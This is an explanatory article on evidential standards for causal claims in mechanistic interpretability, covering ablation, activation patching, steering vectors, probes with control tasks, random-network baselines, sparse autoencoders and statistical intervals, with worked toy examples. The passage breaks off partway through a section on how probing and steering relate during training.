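# Evidential standards for interventional claims about AI models

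## Interventional claims and the ways to intervene on a model

An interventional claim about an AI model is a claim that changing a named thing inside the model changes a named outcome, for stated inputs and relative to a stated comparison. Such claims are routine in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. For example, switching off one part of a language model can make its answers to factual questions worse, adding a vector to its internal state can make its film reviews cheerful, and rewriting a few of its weights can make it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Such experiments are often easy to run, but it is much harder to work out what their results are evidence for.

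*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two routes to an interventional claim. A researcher can take the network apart and work out what each part does, or start from a concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, and look for the part that corresponds to it. Both routes lead to a hypothesis about a component, and the most direct way to test that hypothesis is to intervene on the component.

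### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Tracr* (2023) describes it as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

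A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: for each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as turning negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Write h₀ for the starting vectors, a for the output of a layer's attention heads and m for the output of its MLP. After two layers the residual stream is

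h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the field because it splits the model's computation into separate contributions. But these contributions are not independent. Each layer rescales the stream before using it, and a₂ depends on m₁, so removing m₁ also changes a₂ and m₂. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

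The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for a particular input. A site is the place where a researcher intervenes, which can be a layer, an attention head, a direction in the residual stream or a weight matrix.

### Four ways to intervene

To ablate a component is to remove its contribution by overwriting its activation. Let c(x) be the component's output on input x, and read ":=" as "set to". Three versions are common:

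- Zero ablation: c(x) := 0
- Mean ablation: c(x) := the average of c(x′) over a reference set of inputs
- Resample ablation: c(x) := c(x′), with x′ drawn at random from the reference set

Different ablation methods can give different answers. As an invented example, suppose a component outputs 11 on favourable reviews and 9 on unfavourable ones, and a later component outputs only the excess over 10, so it normally gives 1 for favourable reviews and 0 for unfavourable ones. Zero ablation replaces the 11 or the 9 with 0, a value that the rest of the model may never have received. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that there is nothing special about zero as an activation. Mean ablation over a balanced set inserts 10, which removes the difference between the reviews and keeps what they share. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes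 the general point that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference set and preserve the information that is constant. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes.

Mean and resample ablation also differ from each other. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different insertions. In the invented case, the later component outputs 0 when it receives the mean of 10. Under resampling, it receives 11 half the time and 9 half the time, and its average output is 0.5. A paper that reports only "we ablated the head" leaves out which kind of ablation it used, and the reader needs that to interpret the result.

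No form of ablation changes the weights or anything the model computes before the site. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines ablation as computing every earlier component normally, then setting the chosen one to the new value. The model then recomputes everything after the site from the altered activations. The change in the output includes all the resulting downstream effects, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call it the component's total effect in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

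Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

c(x) := c(s), where s is a source input that the researcher chooses

This works the same way as a single draw of resample ablation and leaves the same things untouched, but the researcher controls the source, which can differ from x in one chosen respect. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one hidden unit holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 9 on the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 15 on the inputs 4, 5, 6. The researcher then runs it on 1, 3, 5 again, but copies in the hidden unit's value from the run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the unit now holds 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 1 + 3 = 4, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, because neither input alone would produce it. One pair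 of inputs is weak evidence, though, and the full test requires the same agreement on all pairs.

Ferrando and colleagues distinguish two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Noising puts an activation from a run on an altered prompt into a normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts an activation from the normal run into the run on the altered prompt to see whether the behaviour comes back.

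Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs:

h := h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen site, v is the steering vector and the multiplier α sets the steering strength. Ablation and patching overwrite the existing activation, but steering shifts it, so the result still depends on the input. Steering leaves the weights and the component of h orthogonal to v unchanged. Within a single forward pass, it also leaves earlier layers unchanged. During generation, however, each steered token becomes part of the next input, so the change reaches every layer.

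Weight editing changes the parameters themselves:

W := W + ΔW

Editing one weight matrix leaves the others unchanged, but the edit persists, so every later input passes through the altered matrix. The effect on a given input depends on ΔW, the change to the matrix. In the simplest case, ΔW = ukᵀ, where k and u are vectors, and the edit adds (k·z)u to the matrix's output for an activation z. If z is at right angles to k, this extra term is zero and the edit has no effect at that point. An edit could therefore be confined to one fact if the vectors for unrelated facts were at exact right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe as plausible but not established, models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the vectors for different features can at best all be nearly at right angles.

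### Computing a steering vector

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason for thinking that a single vector could shift something like sentiment. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the length of an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

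A common method for finding such a direction is the difference of means. For example, in an imaginary model whose residual stream has three numbers per token, we could record the activation at one layer for two favourable and two unfavourable reviews.

| Review | Activation |
|---|---|
| Favourable 1 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Favourable 2 | (4, 1, 2) |
| Mean of favourable | (3, 1, 1) |
| Unfavourable 1 | (0, 3, 2) |
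| Unfavourable 2 | (−2, 5, 0) |
| Mean of unfavourable | (−1, 4, 1) |

Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (4, −3, 0), a vector of length 5. Steering a neutral text with activation (1, 2, 3) at a dose of α = 0.5 adds (2, −1.5, 0), which gives (3, 0.5, 3). The projection onto the direction of v rises from −0.4 to 2.1. The third number stays at 3 because the two groups had the same mean there.

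The subtraction keeps *every* average difference between the two groups. If the favourable reviews are also longer, or mostly about comedies, then v partly reflects those differences, and the subtraction cannot separate them from sentiment. A researcher can also use v for a narrower kind of ablation, removing only the part of the activation that lies along v. For the neutral text this gives (1.32, 1.76, 3), whose projection onto v is zero.

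### The form of a complete claim

Suppose a researcher computes the vector v from a real model, sees that adding it makes reviews more favourable, and calls it "the sentiment direction". That claim is hard to test because it leaves out much of a complete interventional claim, which has six parts.

| Part | What the complete claim states |
|---|---|
| Variable | Sentiment: whether a text is favourable, as human readers judge it |
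| Site | The residual stream after layer 12, at every token position |
| Intervention | Add αv with α = 1, where v is the difference of means between 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable film reviews |
| Outcome | The share of the model's continuations that human raters call favourable |
| Population of inputs | Openings of English film reviews, none of them among the 1,000 behind v |
| Comparison | The same openings with no added vector, and with a matched null |

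A matched null is a comparison intervention of the same size, at the same site and with the same construction, but without the variable under test. Here the researcher can shuffle the favourable and unfavourable labels, recompute the difference of means, and stretch or shrink the result to the length of v. Call that vector r. It shows how much of the change comes from pushing the model by that distance in some direction or other. The quantity at stake is then

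effect = average over inputs x of [ Y(x, with αv added) − Y(x, with αr added) ]

where Y(x) is the share of favourable continuations for opening x. In practice a researcher would repeat this with many shuffles, since a single r might help or hurt by luck.

This version of the claim is much more modest. It covers film reviews but not restaurant reviews, and only one dose. It also drops the word "the", which implied that no other direction would work as well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a related warning about probes in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a model's activations. A probe with 95% accuracy on sentiment does not single out one sentiment direction, because many directions may do about equally well, and the probe may be relying on something that only correlates with sentiment.

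### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder of three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, with the rule that evidence from one rung is not enough to justify a claim on the rung above.

Association describes which things occur together when nobody intervenes. It is written p(y | h), the probability of outcome y among the runs in which the activation happens to be h. Joshi and colleagues imagine a linear probe on layer-12 activations that predicts sentiment labels with 92% accuracy on new text. This result would justify saying that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment, or even that the model uses the information.

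An interventional claim is about what happens when someone sets a value in the model. In Pearl's do-notation, p(y | do(h := h̃)) is the probability of y when the researcher forces the activation h to the value h̃, whatever it would otherwise have been. Steering is written as do(h := h + αv), and a weight edit as do(W := W + ΔW).

p(y | h) can vary with h even when p(y | do(h := h̃)) is the same for every h̃. Suppose favourable reviews contain more exclamation marks, layer 12 encodes their number, and no later layer uses this count. The count then predicts whether the model will continue a review favourably, because both depend on the text of the review. But setting the count to a different value would not affect the continuation.

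Counterfactual questions are about a single case that has already happened. For example, if a model called a review unfavourable, would it have called that review favourable had the layer-12 activation taken its value from another review? Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers from the observed run whatever else determined its outcome, action sets the activation to the new value, and prediction runs the model forward with everything from the first step held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the action step. For raw activations the shortfall looks fairly small, since a researcher who has the prompt and the random seed can rerun the same case. It is larger for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have given a different verdict if it had taken the review as sarcastic, because the researcher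 must first establish which activations amount to taking it as sarcastic.

### The four checks

Four checks bear on an interventional claim. The measurement check tests whether the numbers that stand for the internal variable and the outcome track them. The localisation check tests whether the function is at the named site, rather than elsewhere or spread over many sites. The control check tests whether the intervention moves the outcome as intended, reliably over the stated inputs and by more than a matched null does. The side-effect check identifies what else the intervention changes.

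Evidence justifies a claim when it rules out the plausible ways the claim could be false. Likewise, passing one check justifies the conclusion tested by the next only if the first pass leaves no plausible way to fail the second. For example, a good probe would justify a claim of control if there were no realistic case in which the probe reads the variable correctly but setting the variable does nothing. The exclamation-mark count is such a case, but it is invented, and experiments are needed to find out how often real models behave this way.

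## Measuring the internal variable and the outcome

Every interventional claim depends on two measurements. One is a reading of the internal variable, such as a probe's output or the projection of an activation onto the vector v from the film-review example. The other is a score for the behaviour, such as the share of continuations that raters call favourable. If either is faulty, a researcher can carry out the intervention perfectly and still learn nothing about sentiment.

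A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher says it measures. To test the reliability of v, the researcher could split the 1,000 reviews into two random halves, compute a difference of means from each half and check whether the two vectors point the same way. But if the favourable reviews are also longer, the two vectors may agree partly because both reflect length, and the measurement would then be reliable but not a valid measure of sentiment.

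Outcome scores can fail in the same two ways. Two raters may disagree about the same continuation, or they may agree only because both respond to cheerful words rather than to the reviewer's opinion of the film. *Measurement-Theoretic Evidence*, part of an online framework for assessing claims about model internals, recommends testing reliability with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. In its hypothetical example, an attention head's importance score ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 across resamples, which a single run would not reveal. Validity is harder to establish because nobody has a list of a model's true variables to check against, so the available tests are indirect. For instance, two methods for measuring the same thing should agree, and a method should give a lower score when there is nothing to find. Several popular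 methods have had trouble passing that last test.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may come from what it has learned rather than from how the activations are organised. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe a second time on a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same every time the word occurs. The probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

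Suppose a probe predicts from a word's activation whether the word is favourable ("delightful") or unfavourable ("tedious"), and it is right 95% of the time. The researcher then labels each word by coin toss, retrains the probe on these random labels and gets 90% accuracy on new sentences. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 5 points. This kind of probe can learn almost any two-way sorting of the vocabulary, so its 95% accuracy is very weak evidence about sentiment in particular, even though guessing would give only 50%. A simpler probe with 94% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones would be much better evidence. Low selectivity shows that the probe is a poor test for sentiment, not that the activations lack it.

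Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the three probes were nearly tied. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2 against 96.6) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the tag. A researcher who chose where to intervene by accuracy alone would have chosen the first layer, possibly for the wrong reason.

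*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to using control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best model for that task simply memorises each word's label. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, therefore compares two quite different problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity seemed to mislead. A probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode a random task. That assumption is doubtful, since activations do encode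 which word they came from, and the word determines the random label.

One alternative is to measure description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has to memorise the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require careful tuning of the probe.

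Control tasks are still in use, and researchers now tend to design them around the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching with a particular hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information for a control probe. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This is decent evidence that the probes use information beyond position.

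### Networks with random weights

A researcher can randomise the network instead of the labels. Findings that appear in the randomised network are usually called "dead salmon", after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The same result from that analysis of a living fish could not be trusted either.

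*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same kind of test on BERT, a transformer from 2018. At each layer, a linear probe predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The experiment then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with freshly randomised weights and computed

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (number of random copies + 1)

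For example, if 7 of the 100 copies had matched the real model, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08. Every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

Sentiment can be decoded even from a random network because random layers scramble their input without erasing it. "Delightful" still produces a different vector from "tedious", and a probe can learn the difference. So sentiment is decodable from BERT, and the result only undercuts the further claim that BERT learned to represent it. The evidence against that claim is not conclusive, since a test on 1,000 sentences could miss a modest difference, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. In the experiment on part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper points out that the other layers may still contain the information,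 since much of it is already available in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input.

Similar trouble affects sparse autoencoders, which have been a popular tool for finding features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with most of the z's equal to zero

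Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model write a description of each one from the texts that activate it. They then compute an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a model can use the description to pick out the words on which the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings the automated interpretability scores were close, and for the largest model they overlapped. A further control, in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, scored near chance, so the method does not give everything a high score. Any consistent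 link between latents and words seems to raise the score, and random networks have many such links. For example, one latent in a random network responded to the word "trainers". Its automatic description began with nouns for people who train others, but one of the texts that activated it most was about running shoes.

Heap and colleagues find that the number of different words a latent responds to distinguishes trained models from random ones. In trained models this number increases in later layers, while latents in random models mostly continue to respond to only one or a few words. They say explicitly that sparse autoencoders may well capture things that trained models have learned, but argue that a high average score does not show this.

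In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a different null. They left the language models (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B) unchanged and either froze parts of the autoencoder at random values or let them move only slightly from a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The causal editing result matters most here because it comes from an interventional test, in which the researcher changes a latent and checks whether the intended attribute, and only that attribute, changes in the output. It seems that an intervention can succeed even when the researcher has no good reason to think that the directions it uses are the model's own.

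Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features. In the simpler setting, one common type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while another type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them. In the more realistic setting, where some features are much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other types recovered 7–9%. These results do not show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing, since the handicapped versions still trained their remaining parts on real activations, which is apparently enough to do well on the tests. But a researcher who wants to call a latent "the sentiment feature" needs more evidence than a good score on those tests.

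### Choosing a score for the behaviour

Researchers can score a model's behavior in many ways, and these can give conflicting results for the same intervention. Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary is completing "Overall, I found the film", and an intervention lowers the logit of "good" from 2 to 1 and the logit of "bad" from 4 to 0, while "to" stays at 6.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
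| Logit difference, "good" minus "bad" | −2 | +1 |
| Probability of "good" | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Forced choice between "good" and "bad" | "bad" | "good" |
| Most likely next word | "to" | "to" |

The intervention made both "good" and "bad" less likely, and reduced "bad" more. Whether it made the model more favourable therefore depends on which part of this change is measured, though every measure here is accurate. The logit difference shows a large shift towards "good", but the probability of "good" fell. In a forced choice between the two words, as in a multiple-choice test, the answer flips completely from "bad" to "good". A user who reads only the model's most likely next word would notice no change.

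Logit difference is convenient because it cancels anything that raises or lowers both words equally, but it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Probability includes the rest, but it flattens out near 0 and 1. With only two words to choose from, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. An experiment on prompts where the model is already confident could therefore show a tiny effect in probability and a large one in logits. Multiple choice is even less sensitive, since it shows a change only when the preferred answer changes.

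Free generation is usually the measure closest to the behaviour a claim describes. It is also the noisiest, because one different word early on can change everything after it, and because the texts have to be read and labelled. The labelling is often done by another language model, the judge, which may be unreliable or measure the wrong thing. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of texts in each direction. If an intervention raises the true share of favourable texts about a film from 40% to 60%, the measured share rises from 42% to 58%. This error is tolerable because it shrinks the effect only a little. Now suppose the intervention adds cheerful words without making the opinions of the film more favourable, and the judge still mislabels 10% of the favourable texts but now mislabels 30% of the unfavourable ones. The true share stays at 40%, but the measured share rises from 42% to 54%. This second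 error is much more dangerous, because the intervention itself causes it. To catch it, researchers have to compare the judge's labels with human ratings on the altered texts as well as the normal ones.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a compressed version of itself. The experiment swapped parts of the two networks' internal states in matching ways and scored how well their outputs still agreed. When each part had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, three different scores gave statistically indistinguishable results. At 50%, agreement was 0.674 when scored by counting matching answers and 0.578 when scored on the full output probabilities, and the uncertainty intervals did not overlap. This is a toy model, but the result suggests that the choice of score matters more as the intervention gets harsher.

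The choice of intervention mattered even more than the choice of score. One compressed network matched the original 98.4% of the time under 10% swaps and 55.9% of the time under 50% swaps. A claim that it "preserves the behaviour of the original" would have been hard to interpret without the swap rate.

### How many trials, and when to stop

Certified Interventional Fidelity is a statistical method for turning such scores into claims with stated uncertainty. Asiaee writes the claim as an average,

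θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x from a stated population and interventions i from a stated population,

where Y is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, Y can be the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

Y = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, then the recovery Y is 3/4. The method clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Asiaee argues that this is often acceptable, because extreme values may come from pushing the model into states that it never normally reaches. But clipping changes the claim, since a patch with a recovery of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half averages 0 before clipping and 0.25 after.

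In the simplest case, the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance and draws them independently. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% interval around the observed average, whatever the distribution of the scores:

half-width = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With 200 trials, the margin of error is √(3.69/400), or about 0.10. If the observed average is 0.70, the researcher can claim a true average between about 0.60 and 0.80. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many trials. If the 200 prompts are made from 10 templates with 20 names each, the trials are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

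The film-review claim needs a wider interval because its effect is the difference between steering with v and steering with the matched null. That difference can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the half-width to about 0.19. With 200 openings and this method, the interval around a 15-point advantage over the null would include zero.

The formula fails when the researcher checks the results as they come in and stops once they look good. Each check is another chance for luck to produce an impressive average, and a researcher who stops there never sees the average fall back. Ten separate experiments, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Ten checks of one growing dataset share data, so their combined false-alarm rate is lower than 40% but still above 5%.

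A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every trial, with a 95% guarantee that *all* of the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points, giving trial n a share proportional to 1/n². At 200 trials the half-width is about 0.19 instead of 0.10, so the freedom to check early roughly doubles the interval's width.

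A cleverer version uses betting. For each candidate value of θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against that value, trial by trial, at odds that would be fair if the value were right. If it is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method discards every value against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, wrong values are discarded quickly. Asiaee tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model should choose "Mary". Patching a set of 13 attention heads restored 97% of the behaviour on average. Showing that the true average was at least 90% took 102 trials with betting and 1,875 with the simpler sequence.

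Researchers sometimes concentrate on the cases most likely to fail. This makes failures easier to find, but it also changes the population. To correct for this, they can weight each trial by its probability in the stated population divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme, so that an intervention drawn twice as often counts half as much. The weighted average then still estimates the original θ.

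Searching through many components also increases the number of false alarms. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven false alarms even if none of the heads mattered. The Bonferroni correction tests each head at 1/144 of that level, which widens the fixed-sample interval at 200 trials from about 0.10 to 0.15. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates what happens without the correction. In a BERT with random weights, some components of the activations correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences.

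None of this helps if the score measures the wrong thing. Asiaee says that the method addresses estimating a quantity from limited data, not identification, which is whether the evidence singles out one causal explanation. In the same GPT-2 experiment, a set of just 3 heads also passed the 90% threshold, with an average recovery of 96%. The statistics support both sets equally well, so they can't show which one is *the* circuit.

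### What a passed measurement check justifies

If a probe does better on the real labels than on control labels, the outcome score agrees with human raters on altered and unaltered texts, and the intervals reflect the actual uncertainty, the researcher may say that the variable is decodable at the site and that the score is a sound measure of the behaviour. To claim that the model learned to represent the variable, the researcher would also need to show that the probe does better on the trained model than on random networks.

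Whether the model uses the variable is still an open question. The unused exclamation-mark count from the earlier example could pass the same checks.

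## Whether a variable that can be read can be used to change behaviour

Many steering experiments start from a probe. A researcher trains it to read sentiment from the activations, takes the direction w that it learned, and adds w to the activations in the hope of making the model's reviews more favourable. The reasoning behind this has two premises:

1. The probe reads sentiment along the direction w.
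2. The model's later layers read sentiment along the same direction.

If both are true, moving the activations along w should change what the model writes about the film.

Control tasks and similar tests of a probe check only the premise about the probe. The premise about later layers can still fail, either because those layers don't use the variable, as with the exclamation-mark count, or because they read it along a different direction from the probe's. The second failure is easier to miss because the variable is in the activations and the model does use it.

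### A two-dimensional example

In a hypothetical model with only two numbers per token, unfavourable reviews have an average activation of (0, 0) and favourable ones (4, 1), so the difference of means, Δμ, is (4, 1). Within each group, the first number varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the second, independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages are therefore two standard deviations apart on each number, so both numbers distinguish the groups equally well, even though the difference in the first is four times as large.

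If the variation follows a bell curve, the best linear probe weights each number by the difference between its averages divided by its variance. That gives 4/4 = 1 for the first number and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second, so w = (1, 4), which is about 62 degrees from Δμ.

Adding Δμ to an average unfavourable review moves it to (4, 1), the average favourable review. Adding w, which has the same length, moves it to (1, 4). The probe's score is the first number plus four times the second, which gives 17 here and 8 for the average favourable review, so the probe would classify the result as extremely favourable. But the second number is now six standard deviations above the favourable average, and practically no real review has one that high. The first number has moved only a quarter of the way to the favourable average, so if later layers use only that number, steering with w has a quarter of the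 effect of steering with Δμ.

But if later layers use only the second number, w has four times the effect of Δμ. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the researcher can't use it to tell which kind of model this is.

### Where reading and steering peak

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two in real models:

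w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ is the covariance within the groups, which describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects Δμ for this variation, as the best probe does. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension. In the two-number model τ is 2.125, and the family looks like this:

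| λ | Direction, scaled to length 1 | AUROC as a probe | Change in the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.24, 0.97) | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| τ | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Infinite (Δμ) | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.93 | 0.97 |

AUROC is the probability that a random favourable review gets a higher score than a random unfavourable one. Here λ = 0 gives the highest AUROC because we know the covariance exactly. In a real model, researchers have to estimate the covariance for thousands of dimensions from fewer texts than dimensions, and a moderate λ makes the probe less sensitive to errors in the estimate.

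The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, steering counted as effective if it raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, steering had to raise the odds of positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same size of side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Otherwise, a direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more.

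In all six combinations of model and variable, reading worked best at or near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while steering worked best much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. Gemma's results show that a poor probe can still be a usable steering vector. Its Δμ had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not much better than guessing, but adding it still changed the model's behaviour.

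Sentiment at first looked like a partial exception, because the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. But the probe was computed from up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the effect of the direction at λ = τ fell from 76–100% of that of Δμ to 22–54%. The best probe also moved closer to Δμ, though the steering peak was still further along. Computing a direction from full reviews and testing it on openings could easily mislead a researcher about how well probes steer.

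A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ affects behaviour. The cosine between the probe directions and Δμ was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along the probe directions to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along Δμ, so they would still have less effect. The calculation correctly predicted where steering peaked in all six cases, but it underestimated how well the probe directions worked in Gemma.

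Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and variable. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for reading. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ did not steer at all. The best ranges for reading and steering overlapped in four of the 59, which the rule allowed, and did not overlap in the other 55. Because the 60 cases share three models and two datasets, they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments. Still, an unlucky choice of layer is unlikely to explain the result.

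How much less effective the probe's direction is than Δμ for steering depends on the variable. The same study tested a third variable, whether the model can produce the right answer to a factual question, by steering towards "unknown" to make the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model was wrong and gave inconsistent answers, Δμ raised the share of such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the choice of direction made little or no difference in Qwen and Gemma.

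### Reading and steering during training

Studying a finished model shows how reading a variable relates to steering with it at only one point in training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracks both through training in the Pythia models, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. It covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Its four kinds of task include some with distracting cues and some where the right answer conflicts with a learned bias.

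At each checkpoint, Xun measured three things. One was the AUROC of a linear probe for the target variable, and another was how well the model's own output scores separated the same labels. The third was the effect of adding the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, on the logit of the designated answer minus the highest other logit. Xun compared this effect with those of random directions of the same length at the same site and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the random effects. Part of the record for the largest model looks like this:

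| Training step | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the model's own output | Steering effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.51 | −2.43 |
| 8,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.56 | +2.49 |
| 143,000 | at least 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.56 |

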